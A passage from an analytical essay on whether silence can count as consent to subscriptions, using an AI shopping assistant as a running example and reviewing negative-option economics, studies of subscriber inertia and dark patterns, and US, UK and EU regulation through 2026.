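A user who could have read the message but didn't is a harder case. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward changes the board meeting so that one member, who could easily have listened, is daydreaming when Jones makes the announcement. Edward thinks it would be quite normal to tell the member later that he had consented and has to come. He suggests requiring responsibility instead of intention, so that a person consents only if he is responsible for giving the sign. This still protects people from consenting by accident, though less fully.

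Edward is probably right about the board member, but listening is part of a board member's job. It is much less clear that a person is responsible for reading an assistant's messages, particularly if they use the assistant so that they don't have to think about purchases like cat food. No version of the responsibility requirement covers the user on the plane, unless people have a duty to check for messages before takeoff.

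In another version, the user reads the message at once and doesn't want the plan, but can refuse only by phoning the seller and waiting forty minutes. This is a milder version of the back handspring example, and condition 4 probably rules it out. Simmons's conditions have more trouble with smaller obstacles. Refusing the worthless $1.90 product in the earlier example takes effort worth $2, which is still reasonably easy, and the consequences of refusing are far from extremely harmful. So if asking for consent was otherwise appropriate, every household that stays silent seems to have consented, although nobody wanted the product.

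Simmons was thinking about citizens and governments, where dissent can lead to things like exile, so his high threshold isn't surprising. *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011) sets a stricter one, requiring the burden of registering dissent to be insignificant. A better test for sales would compare the burden of objecting with what the person loses by staying silent. A forty-minute phone call is a trivial burden if it saves someone's house, but an unreasonable one if it only avoids a $15 charge.

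People may object to having to opt out at all, not only to the effort it takes. A woman interviewed for *‘It’s like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men’*, a study of people who planned to opt out of organ donation in the UK, asked, "why should I have to go and take my name off a register?"

The third kind of user sees every notice and ignores it from habit. This user knows that silence counts as a yes, knows the deadline and could refuse with one word. All five conditions may hold, depending on how much awareness condition 1 requires, but the intention seems to be missing. A few such users may really have decided that small purchases aren't worth their attention and that the assistant can go ahead. Others have just stopped taking the notices in, though their silence looks the same from outside.

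Silence is weaker evidence of consent when people habitually ignore notices. Suppose 30 of 100 users would want a plan if they thought about it and 70 would not. If all 70 refuse, the 30 silent users all want the plan. If half of each group ignores every notice, only 35 users refuse, and 30 of the 65 silent users, or about 46 percent, want the plan. If 90 percent of each group ignores every notice, the figure falls to about 32 percent, barely above the 30 percent that the sender could have assumed without sending a notice. In general, if *w* is the share of users who want the plan and *h* is the share who ignore every notice, the share of silent users who want it is *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *h*).

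The sender has some control over *h*, because people who get forty notices a day learn to ignore them. That is a reason to be slower to hold this user responsible than the daydreaming board member, whose chairman had not been making constant announcements for the past month. *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* considers a related objection, that systems relying on silence are slightly manipulative because they exploit a common defect in how people make decisions.

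### Agreeing in advance that silence will mean yes

Subscriptions and AI agents both have an answer to these difficulties, which is that the customer agreed to the arrangement beforehand. Suppose the cat food user had ticked a box during setup that read, "If I don't object to a notice, treat my silence as approval." The argument would then go like this:

1. At setup, the user knowingly and freely agreed that silence after a notice would count as a yes.
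2. People can decide in advance what their own later silence will mean.
3. The agreement covers the transaction described in the notice.
4. The user had a fair chance to object and didn't.
5. So the user consented to the transaction.

For a subscription, the transaction is the next charge, and there may be no notice beyond the original terms.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about what the screen showed and whether the user understood it, and regulators have focused mostly on it. Premise 2 is hard to reject, and the judge in *Re Selectmove* accepted something close to it. Simmons says that his conditions needn't hold if the silent person somehow confirms that the silence is meant as consent, although a confirmation about one particular silence is easier to trust than a general one given months earlier. Edward goes further and imagines a board whose members agree, when they join, that silence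 after a clear proposal will count as consent whatever they intend by it. He asks why intentional consent can't change people's rights in this way if it can change them at all.

Premise 4 again raises the problem of unread, burdensome and ignored notices. A company could try to avoid it by stating that silence counts as consent even if the user never sees the notice. The consent would then rest entirely on the standing permission the user gave at setup, and the notice would be only a courtesy.

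Someone who signs up for a $15 plan, knowing that it charges every month until canceled, has consented to the charges, and their silence in March isn't needed to establish that. Consent is harder to establish when the earlier agreement and the later silence each have to make up for what the other lacks. The company points to the user's silence after the notice because the setup box didn't cover cat food plans, and it points to the setup box because the user was on a plane. The user didn't decide to pay $15 a month at either point, and it is hard to see how combining the two produces that decision.

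The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, and on whether the first yes can cover terms that the user didn't know when giving it. The strongest reply is that people routinely agree to unknown terms and the law holds them to it. Hillman and Rachlinski (2002), in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, put the share of paper contracts that are standard forms at about 99 percent, and few consumers read them. Barnett (2002), in *Consenting to Form Contracts*, argues that a contract rests on a person's visible intention to be legally bound, which someone can have without reading the terms. He thinks critics of form contracts go wrong by treating a contract as a set of promises, since nobody can promise to do something without knowing what it is. He would still let judges examine some unread terms more closely than negotiated ones. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal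 Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, adds that contract law often binds people who have only a limited awareness of what they are agreeing to, so form contracts are not unusual in this respect.

This reply defeats the simple claim that consent never extends to unknown terms. Simmons would have to accept this too, since a person who lets a friend handle his finances doesn't know what the friend will buy. But the terms of an ordinary form contract exist when the customer signs, and a suspicious customer can read them. The cat food plan wasn't in the setup terms, and even the company that runs the assistant couldn't have known about it. Barnett's argument needs an extra step to cover transactions that a person or software picks later.

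In medical research, biobanks store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet. Since 2018, US rules for federally supported research have allowed donors to give "broad consent" to unspecified future uses. An ethics committee usually checks whether each new use falls within the original consent, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* contrasts this with "blanket consent," which has no limits. Broad consent typically excludes some kinds of research and comes with safeguards such as ethics review or a right to withdraw. But it can last up to 30 years in Europe, and the rules and values that donors relied on may change in that time.

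A first yes can probably cover unknown transactions if it has limits that someone other than the party relying on it can check. How tight those limits need to be is open to argument. *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, by Ching, describes scholarly views ranging from consent to everything except the radically unexpected to consent only to what the parties specifically negotiated. Ching's own view is that people consent to pay the market price. That would protect the cat food user from a $90 bag, but it wouldn't settle whether "keep the house supplied" allows the assistant to start a subscription.

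## Negative option selling and the profit from inaction

Sellers have used negative options for decades. In these arrangements, a customer's initial agreement covers later charges. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, recognizes four forms, which differ mainly in how the seller interprets the customer's silence.

In a prenotification plan, such as a book or music club, the seller sends a notice before each shipment and treats silence as an order, shipping the item and charging the customer unless they decline. Few such clubs are left. The FTC estimated in *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a request for public comment, that 25 sellers were subject to its rule on these plans in 2024.

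In a continuity plan, the customer agrees at the start to regular deliveries, of bottled water for example, and the seller treats failure to cancel as consent to the next one, without sending a notice first. An automatic renewal follows a fixed term, such as a year of a magazine, and the seller treats silence at the end of the term as consent to another. In a free-to-pay conversion, the customer gets a free or very cheap trial, and the seller treats failure to cancel before it ends as consent to the full price.

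One sale can combine several forms. The cat food plan starts as a free trial and turns into a continuity plan. The assistant's 6 p.m. message looks most like a book club's notice, except that the book club's customers have already signed up.

Sellers can also attach a negative option to another purchase. In an upsell, a customer who has just bought one thing gets an offer for another, sometimes from a second company. According to an FTC staff report (2009), panelists at a 2007 workshop said offers from a second company had caused considerable dissatisfaction. Customers might not realize they had bought anything more, or know who the second seller was.

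### Why the model is lawful and often useful

*Felthouse* does not prevent negative option selling, because the buyer agrees at the start that the seller may treat later offers as accepted unless the buyer rejects them. John had never agreed that his silence would count as acceptance. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), the main federal statute on online negative option sales, regulates the practice but does not ban it.

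Many customers like the arrangement. A person who reads the same newspaper every morning doesn't want to renew the subscription every month, and would be annoyed if it stopped. The seller saves the cost of sending renewal notices and can plan its stock. It may also offer a gift or a free trial to attract people who dislike having to cancel. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying in March 2026 that these subscriptions can lower transaction costs and keep service uninterrupted.

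Katz's comparison of the effort of replying supports automatic renewal when most subscribers want another month, as established customers probably do, but not when most would rather stop.

### What inaction is worth to a seller

Suppose 1,000 people take a free trial of a $15 monthly plan. 300 of them want it and stay for twelve paid months, paying 300 × 12 × $15 = $54,000. The other 700 don't want it, but none of them cancels before the first charge. After each payment, 20 percent of those who remain cancel. So 700 of them pay in the first month, 560 in the second, 448 in the third and, by the twelfth, 60. Together they pay about $48,900, nearly half of the seller's revenue.

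More generally, if a share *c* of the remaining unwilling customers cancels after each payment, the unwilling customers pay a total of 700 × $15 × (1 − (1 − *c*)^12) / *c* over twelve months. The seller can lower *c*, for instance by replacing a cancel button with a phone line.

| Share cancelling after each payment | Paid by the 700 in twelve months | Share of total revenue | Unwilling customers still paying in month 12 |
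|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $21,000 | 28% | 0 |
| 20% | $48,900 | 48% | 60 |
| 10% | $75,300 | 58% | 220 |
| 5% | $96,500 | 64% | 398 |

Lowering the cancellation rate from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth about $26,500 to the seller. Earning that much by improving the product would require 147 more customers who want the plan enough to keep it for a year, on top of the 300 it has, and that probably costs more than making cancellation harder.

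Silence is also weakest as evidence of consent at the first charge, when only 30 percent of the silent customers want the plan. If 20 percent of the unwilling customers cancel at each payment, the willing ones become a majority by the fifth payment. If only 5 percent cancel each time, that takes almost a year and a half.

All these figures assume that the same 1,000 people sign up no matter how hard it is to cancel. If people can foresee the difficulty, some of them won't sign up, and the seller will gain less.

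### Evidence from replaced cards

When a payment card expires or gets lost, its details stop working, so a subscriber's silence usually ends the subscription instead of renewing it. To keep the service, the subscriber has to enter the new card's details. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) treated card replacement as a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can study as if they had. They used records from a large US payment card network to follow subscribers to ten popular services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. Each subscriber had a card replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up.

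The share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by about 8 points a month around a card replacement. The larger drop doesn't seem to be explained by people moving their spending to a different card, because spending on groceries and gas recovered completely on the replacement card.

To translate the drop into revenue, Einav and colleagues fitted two models. In one, customers who no longer value a service cancel only in months when they happen to think about it. They think about it in 18 percent of months on average, close to the 20 percent in the example above. The figure ranges from about 4 percent to 50 percent across the ten services. This forgetfulness raises revenue by an average of 87 percent compared with customers who always pay attention. The increase is only 14 percent for one service but 230 percent for another,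 because subscribers to the second who would have left after about 4 months stay for about 14.

The other model assumes that customers always pay attention but find it a burden to cancel, or to renew when a card changes. On that assumption, the average increase in revenue is 120 percent. The researchers can't distinguish the two explanations using the card data. They think inattention probably matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

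Someone may let a subscription lapse because they haven't got around to typing in a new card number, even though they like the service. About 20 percent of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months of the study. But the pattern fits other findings that Einav and colleagues cite. The Danish competition authority found in 2022 that subscribers whose payments failed were 70 percent more likely to cancel, and an older study of gym memberships, by DellaVigna and Malmendier, found that people on automatically renewing contracts waited a long time to cancel.

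In *Discussion*, comments on the card study for an FTC conference, Strulov-Shlain agreed that much of the sellers' revenue came from people who would rather not be customers, but thought it "unclear just how bad" this was. The right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but does little for someone who remembers and faces forty minutes on hold. Making subscriptions lapse every six months unless the customer renews would help in either case. Einav and colleagues estimate that it would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in both models, assuming it didn't change prices or who signs up.

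### The newspaper experiment

Card records show only people who subscribed. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) uses a 2018 experiment with a large European newspaper to find out who stays away. About 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall saw a randomly chosen trial offer. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). After the trial, a subscription cost every reader €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. To cancel, readers had to call, write or use a contact page.

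During the trial period, 35 percent fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically, which suggests that some readers noticed the renewal term and doubted they would cancel in time. The researchers calculate that a price increase of about €4 would have had a similar effect. Over the whole study, including the 20 months after the trial, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent.

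Readers who did accept automatic renewal behaved much like the forgetful subscribers in the card study. Miller and colleagues estimated that an unwilling subscriber had about an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel each month. Usage data are consistent with this, although the groups are small. Among 85 people who had taken a two-week trial for €0.99 and were still subscribed after it renewed automatically, about half visited the site at least once in the following two weeks, compared with 91 percent of the 75 people whose trial ended by itself and who subscribed again.

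The two effects nearly cancelled out for the newspaper. Automatic renewal brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw the offer, compared with average revenue of 29 cents, and by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Losing almost a quarter of its potential subscribers for such a small gain looks like a poor trade for a business that also sells advertising.

Miller and colleagues then used a model to estimate how many people foresee their own inertia. In the main version of the model, about 46 percent of readers are inert, and only 8 percent of the inert wrongly expect to cancel on time. I am wary of relying on the 8 percent figure.

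Fewer than 0.3 percent of the readers subscribed during the trial period, so the estimate relies on a small group and on the model's assumptions. In another version of the model, where the effort of cancelling varies and people can be partly wrong about it, an estimated 77 percent underestimate it, with a range of 13 to 80 percent. The experiment directly shows that many people avoid automatic renewal, and this finding is much more reliable than any estimate of how many people understand their own behavior.

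### Screens that produce a yes

The newspaper told readers about renewal and cancellation before they signed up. Other sellers use dark patterns, which are screens designed to steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well these work on a representative sample of American adults. After a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. Participants could then keep or refuse the plan.

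In the control group, 11 percent kept it. A second group saw mild dark patterns. Their first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options," and anyone who chose the second had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. Acceptance rose to 26 percent. A third group also had to get through several screens of information with ten-second countdowns, and 42 percent accepted, or 37 percent if people who quit the survey count as refusing. This aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one caused no meaningful backlash, so a seller has more reason to use the mild one.

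Strahilevitz (2022) described a second experiment, with 3,777 people, in slides for California's privacy agency. Some participants saw the question "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third said yes, which meant accepting the plan, but only half of them knew they had accepted it. Even a click was poor evidence of consent, and any later silence would have been weaker evidence still, since people can't cancel a plan they don't know they have. Putting the price in small grey print at the bottom of the page left participants in a better mood than the control group.

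Newer studies have looked mostly at privacy choices, where refusing also takes effort. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie requests they saw. Hiding an option behind one extra click influenced people more than changing colors or other visual details. In a later experiment by Strahilevitz and others, more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake streaming service. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that dark patterns worked even on participants told to protect their privacy as well as they could. The 2021 study had found less educated people more vulnerable to mild dark patterns, but the streaming study found effects across all levels of education. Warning people, or protecting only some groups, may therefore not help much.

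### How far customers see it coming

The card study and the newspaper experiment give very similar estimates of how slowly people cancel. They differ on whether subscribers foresee their own inertia, partly because Einav and colleagues assume that they don't, while Miller and colleagues test whether they do. The samples also differ, because people who know that they forget to cancel tend to avoid automatic renewal and so are missing from the card records. Miller and colleagues estimate that people who don't foresee their inertia can be up to five times as common among those who accept automatic renewal as among readers in general.

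The two results can both be true, because most people may be careful while the 700 unwilling customers in the example are mostly people who weren't. The effect on the seller is less certain. If the seller in the example let every trial lapse unless the customer renewed, it would lose the $48,900 and need about 272 more willing customers, each staying for a year, to make up for it. The newspaper's results suggest that a seller could recover much of the loss by attracting more willing customers, but results from one newspaper aren't enough to show whether this holds for gyms or phone apps.

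Strahilevitz's second experiment fits less well with the idea of careful customers. The monthly price after the free trial was either $8.99 or $38.99. At the low price 19.8 percent accepted, compared with 17.3 percent at the high price, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People who expected to forget to cancel should have cared about a price more than four times as high. About 74 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the first month, which Strahilevitz thought was probably too optimistic. But these people were answering a survey and were never charged. The newspaper's readers had to provide real payment details, which may have made them more careful.

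The visibility of renewal terms probably also explains some of the disagreement. Customers can avoid a renewal term only if they notice it, and many dark patterns make such terms hard to notice. Trial length may have a similar effect. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats the length of a free trial mainly as a way for the seller to manage customers' attention.

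An AI agent changes who notices a free trial offer and its end date. The cat food user may always turn down free trials because past ones ended in a year of charges, but that caution doesn't help if the assistant accepts a trial while the user is on a plane. The same assistant could also record the trial's end date and cancel the day before, so the seller would earn nothing from this user's forgetfulness.

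## The rules on negative options from 1973 to 2026

Few subscribers have had an assistant to cancel a trial for them, so lawmakers have tried to protect them by regulating sellers. In the United States, the FTC and Congress have responded to abuses by mail, phone and web with separate rules, each covering little beyond one medium or one kind of plan.

### The book club rule

The FTC adopted its Negative Option Rule in February 1973, when the typical seller was a book or record club. A dishonest club could profit from its members' silence by mailing the notice of the next selection too late for a refusal to arrive in time, or by hiding the number of records a new member had to buy.

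Under the rule, as the FTC summarized it in March 2026, a club must disclose seven terms before anyone joins, including how to refuse a selection, any minimum purchase, the right to cancel and how often notices will come. It must give members at least ten days to refuse each selection. If it allows less time, it must credit members for returned selections and pay the return postage.

This rule was an early regulation of an objection window, and it secures much of what Simmons requires for silence to count as consent, such as a definite period and a known way to object. It also makes the club pay when the period is too short. The club doesn't have to prove that the member saw the notice, but members are much more likely to see it within ten days than within the few hours the cat food user apparently had.

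The rule covers only prenotification plans for goods, so it now applies to few sellers. For free trials, continuity plans and automatic renewals, the FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 5 is flexible, but whether a plan violates it depends on the details of each seller's advertisements and conduct, and a first violation generally brings no civil penalty. A separate telemarketing rule covers offers made by phone.

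### The Senate investigation of 2009

In May 2009 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Jay Rockefeller, began investigating Affinion, Vertrue and Webloyalty, three Connecticut companies that sold discount club memberships through other companies' websites.

A customer would buy something, such as flowers or movie tickets, from a familiar site. Around checkout, a screen would offer $10 cash back on the next purchase. A customer who typed in an email address and clicked "yes" joined a club with a free trial. The retailer then gave the customer's card number to the club, a practice known as data pass. After the trial, the club charged a monthly fee until the customer cancelled.

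Most people know they are buying something when they type in a card number. These customers had typed theirs in only once, for the flowers, and many didn't realize they had bought anything else.

The committee's staff reported in November 2009 that more than 450 websites and retailers had worked with the three companies. Together, the companies and their partners had made more than $1.4 billion from these sales, and $792 million of that went to the websites and retailers. The clubs had enrolled more than 30 million people since 1999, and about 4 million were still members. Most members who called the companies wanted to cancel or to find out what the charge was.

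The retailers' share may be the most important of these figures. The retailers were well-known businesses with reputations to lose, yet they found it worthwhile to sell their customers' card numbers to a company those customers had never heard of.

### The three duties under ROSCA

Congress responded in December 2010 with ROSCA, which bans data pass. A club that sells through another company's checkout must get the full card number, name, address and contact information from the customer. The customer must take an additional step to show consent, such as clicking a confirmation button.

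Congress said in the act's findings that the clubs had exploited customers' expectation that they could accept or reject the membership when the free trial ended. Customers thus assumed that silence would mean no, as it ordinarily does in contract law.

ROSCA also has a general section on negative options sold online. A seller may not charge a customer through one unless it:

1. clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information;
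2. obtains the customer's express informed consent before charging the account; and
3. provides simple mechanisms to stop recurring charges.

These duties apply to "any person," so they seem to cover both outside clubs and companies that bill their own customers. Uber has disputed this in court, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules.

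In September 2025 a federal judge held that Amazon had broken the first duty by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of its Prime membership. The order matters because a customer who learns the price after entering a card number has already completed most of the steps of buying, and may be less inclined to stop and read.

The FTC can seek civil penalties and refunds for violations of ROSCA, which makes it a much stronger tool than section 5 alone. But ROSCA applies only online, and it doesn't define "material terms" or "simple mechanisms," as Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* points out.

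### What express informed consent means

ROSCA doesn't define "express informed consent" either, so courts have had to decide what it means from the facts of each case. For consent to be express, the customer has to do something that shows agreement to the charge. Clicking a clearly labeled button is enough, but leaving a pre-ticked box alone is much weaker evidence.

Whether consent is informed depends mostly on what the screen showed. Courts consider the overall impression a page would give an ordinary customer, taking into account the size, color and position of the text. If a page offers a free credit report in large type and mentions a monthly fee in small type, a customer who clicks the button consents to the report but not to the fee. Sellers usually meet both of the first two duties or neither, because a customer can't give informed consent to a term that the seller hid.

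Under ROSCA, a court asks what the customer could reasonably understand from the seller's screen, whereas a court applying the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer* would look at the click from the seller's side. A click can therefore satisfy the contract test without justifying the charge under ROSCA.

The consent must also come from the person being billed. Several courts have held under section 5 that billing people without their express informed consent is unfair. One of them ruled against Amazon in 2016 because children had tapped the buttons for in-app purchases and their parents had received the bills. An AI agent's click raises a similar problem, except that the user chose to let the agent shop.

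Courts haven't settled whether a customer must agree to the renewal term separately from the purchase. In a 2021 policy statement, the FTC said that sellers should get separate consent, but the statement isn't binding, and businesses have opposed the idea ever since.

### The click-to-cancel rule and its annulment

The FTC had already considered widening the 1973 rule, but left it unchanged after a review that ended in 2014 because it thought ROSCA and the telemarketing rule might be enough. At that time, courts let the FTC recover customers' money under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court ended this in 2021, which gave the FTC a stronger reason to want a rule whose violation would allow refunds.

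The FTC began reconsidering its negative option rule in 2019 and proposed a new one in 2023. It received more than 16,000 comments and adopted the final version in October 2024. The new rule covered every kind of negative option in every medium. It prohibited misrepresenting any material fact and required sellers to disclose the main terms right next to the button or box where the customer agreed to them. Customers had to consent to the negative option separately from the rest of the purchase. Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up, which gave the rule its popular name, "click to cancel."

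Under this rule, a seller who signed people up on a website could not have required them to cancel by phone. The rule did much less for people who forget. The FTC had proposed an annual reminder but dropped it from the final version.

A court then struck down the rule because the FTC had not issued a required preliminary analysis. Section 22 of the FTC Act requires this analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives when a rule will have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The FTC estimated that its rule would fall below this threshold and skipped the analysis. An administrative law judge at the agency later found that the rule would exceed the threshold, but the FTC issued only the final analysis, which it published with the finished rule.

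The FTC had estimated that about 106,000 businesses used negative options, so the rule would reach the $100 million threshold if complying cost them an average of $943 each. The judge calculated that even at the lowest hourly rates, the total would pass $100 million if each business used more than about 23 hours of professional help. Few companies could redesign their checkout and cancellation pages in that time.

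On July 8, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit vacated the rule in *Custom Communications v. FTC*, six days before businesses had to comply with all of it. The court held that the businesses challenging the rule had "lost a notable opportunity to dissuade the FTC" from adopting it. It didn't decide whether the FTC had the power to make such a rule. It also said it did not endorse unfair and deceptive negative options, a point that the Consumer Federation of America, National Consumer Law Center and National Consumers League (2026) emphasize in a joint comment to the FTC.

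The decision brought the 1973 rule back into force. The FTC has continued to sue subscription sellers under section 5 and ROSCA.

### California and New York City

About 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewals, according to Jones Day, and some are stricter than the annulled rule. California's has been in force since 2010, and the state has tightened it several times. It requires sellers to show the renewal terms clearly, get the customer's affirmative consent to them and let people who signed up online cancel online. Since July 2025, sellers must also keep a record of the consent and send an annual reminder with the price and a way to cancel.

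California law also partly closes the gap that free trials leave in the federal statute on unordered goods. If a seller sends goods under an automatic renewal without the customer's affirmative consent to the renewal terms, the goods are an unconditional gift, and the customer can keep them without paying.

New York City has adopted the central idea of the federal rule. From October 1, 2026, businesses there must make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. Bode (2026) reports in *click to cancel* that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the 2024 federal rule, has advised the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

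State and city rules may affect customers elsewhere, since a national seller might find it cheaper to build one cancellation page than thirty. But a seller can also check a customer's address and offer easy cancellation only where the law requires it.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has more protections for customers who forget about their subscriptions. While preparing the law, the government estimated that people in the UK were spending £1.6 billion a year on unwanted subscriptions. Sellers must send a reminder before a free or cheap trial becomes a full-price plan, and then usually every six months. Customers get 14 days to change their minds after signing up, and another 14 days after a trial converts or a plan renews for a year or more. They can also cancel by sending the seller a single clear message.

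The second 14-day period matters most for silence. Under the UK rules, silence at the end of the trial would start the paid plan, but the user would have two weeks to cancel it. The cat food user could therefore come home after the first $15 charge, find a plan that nobody asked for, and still cancel within that period.

These subscription rules depend on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government moved their start from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

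EU law gives consumers less protection at the end of a free trial. They have 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online withdrawal function. But in a 2023 case about the tutoring company Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer normally gets this right only once, at the start of the trial. The customer gets it a second time only if the seller didn't clearly explain that the service would cost money after the trial.

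The European Commission plans to deal with subscriptions in a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2024 review of consumer law estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, though that figure covers much more than subscriptions. The Commission asked for public comments in 2025, and its work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away.

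### The rulemaking of 2026

The FTC restarted the rulemaking on March 11, 2026, with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for information that contains no draft rule. Comments closed on April 13, and Jones Day counted about 100. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that after reviewing them, the FTC may propose a rule or do nothing further. In *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), ZwillGen expects an amended rule to take years. As of December 2026, the 1973 book club rule is still the one in force.

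Consumer groups asked why the FTC had restarted the rulemaking when it could have supplied the missing analysis. The American Economic Liberties Project estimates that a year's delay will lead to about 43,800 more complaints. The delay may have a benefit, though, because the FTC is using the notice to request detailed figures on costs, and a rule supported by better figures would be harder to annul.

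Business groups mostly argue that the FTC already has enough power. *CEI Comments RE*, a comment from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, compares the 90 complaints the FTC receives a day with the number of subscriptions that people cancel. Its lowest estimate is 476,000 successful cancellations a day, or about 5,300 for every complaint.

This comparison shows that many people manage to cancel, but it provides little information about those who don't. Someone who has forgotten a subscription neither cancels nor complains, and the newspaper experiment suggests that such people are common among unwilling subscribers. Many people who notice a charge probably call their bank, not a federal agency. The trend in complaints is more informative than the total. The FTC reports that complaints rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 in 2025, although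 growth in subscriptions could explain part of the rise.

SIIA and CCIA (2026), two trade associations for software and internet companies, object to separate consent. They report that where the law requires a separate box, up to half of one member's users missed it and had to subscribe again, which they take as evidence that the box gets in the way of people who want to subscribe. It may well do so, but if that many users overlooked a box they had to tick, it is hard to be confident that they read the renewal terms printed near the button.

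SIIA and CCIA also say cancelling is already quick. At one company, the median time was 8.7 seconds and the average was 39 seconds. An average more than four times the median suggests some customers took far longer than most. The figures also seem to cover only people who finished cancelling, and the FTC asks separately in its notice how often people try to cancel and fail.

Their evidence on "save" offers, which are discounts for customers who are about to leave, is better. At one company, about 5 percent of customers accepted an offer and saved an average of $22 each, or roughly $11 million in total. This implies that about 10 million people saw an offer and 9.5 million declined it. If declining took ten seconds, those customers spent about 26,000 hours on it altogether, which is a fairly small loss next to $11 million. The savings are probably overstated, however, because customers who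 would otherwise have cancelled spend more by staying, even at a discount.

The FTC dropped its proposed limits on save offers from the 2024 rule, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes, but it has now asked whether such offers are unfair. The three consumer groups that commented jointly would allow a short offer on the cancellation page and prohibit a series of pop-ups. That seems a sensible compromise, since it keeps the discount and removes most of the delay.

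Smaller companies worry more about liability. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology firms, objects that the FTC sues owners and officers personally, and that a broad rule could force developers to rebuild their sign-up pages. Another complaint is that the 2024 rule penalized false statements about any material fact, even one unrelated to renewal. This criticism of the drafting is fair, and the FTC could address it by limiting the ban to false statements about the subscription's terms.

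The FTC answers that existing law gives sellers different duties online, by phone and in print, and that lawsuits against individual companies haven't stopped the abuse. It has asked businesses to estimate each expense separately and to suggest changes that would make compliance cheaper for small firms. It is also considering exemptions. EPIC (2026), writing with other civil society groups, opposes exemptions for whole industries. They argue that an exempt company selling online would still have to follow ROSCA and wouldn't know whether "simple" cancellation meant something different under that law.

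TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, wants the rule to apply only to contracts longer than one month. Read literally, this exemption would exclude most monthly plans, including the cat food plan, and so remove much of the rule's coverage.

Consumer groups want to go further than the 2024 rule did. EPIC's coalition would require companies to ask for consent again just before a free trial turns into a paid plan, so that silence would count as a refusal. The three consumer groups would require a notice before every charge. A household with seven monthly subscriptions would get 84 notices a year, and many people would probably stop reading them. The groups would let customers choose to get fewer notices or opt out.

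### AI agents in the rulemaking

The FTC's notice has 98 questions, and none mentions AI agents. In the closest one, the FTC asks whether third parties, such as subscription management companies, help enroll customers or cancel for them, and how this affects disclosure and consent. An AI agent could fit that description, although most of the examples are firms that work for the seller.

TechNet, a trade association, argues that AI agents will manage subscriptions and work through cancellation screens for their users, so a rule that counts clicks will soon be out of date. Two other trade associations, SIIA and CCIA, make a similar point about AI assistants. The argument is partly right, because ten screens are no great burden to software, but customers without an agent would still have to click through all ten. TechNet also wants sellers to be free to check a customer's identity before cancelling,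 and an agent could easily get stuck at that step.

Both comments treat AI agents as a way to cancel subscriptions. Neither addresses what happens when an agent signs its user up, and EPIC's coalition letter doesn't mention agents. TechNet also asks the FTC not to hinder sellers' use of saved billing information, a request that bears directly on such sign-ups. ROSCA's first duty assumes that customers read the terms and then enter their card details. An agent with a saved card can subscribe without its user entering the number, much as the discount clubs' customers did before 2010.

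## What the enforcement cases found

ROSCA stopped retailers from passing their customers' card numbers to discount clubs, but sellers could still misuse the cards that customers gave them directly. By the middle of 2026 the FTC had brought more than 50 cases under the act. In many of them the customer never clearly agreed to a subscription, and in others the customer agreed but then couldn't cancel. The closest parallel in the record to software that holds its user's card is an older set of FTC cases under section 5, in which children bought things with a parent's saved card.

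### Amazon Prime

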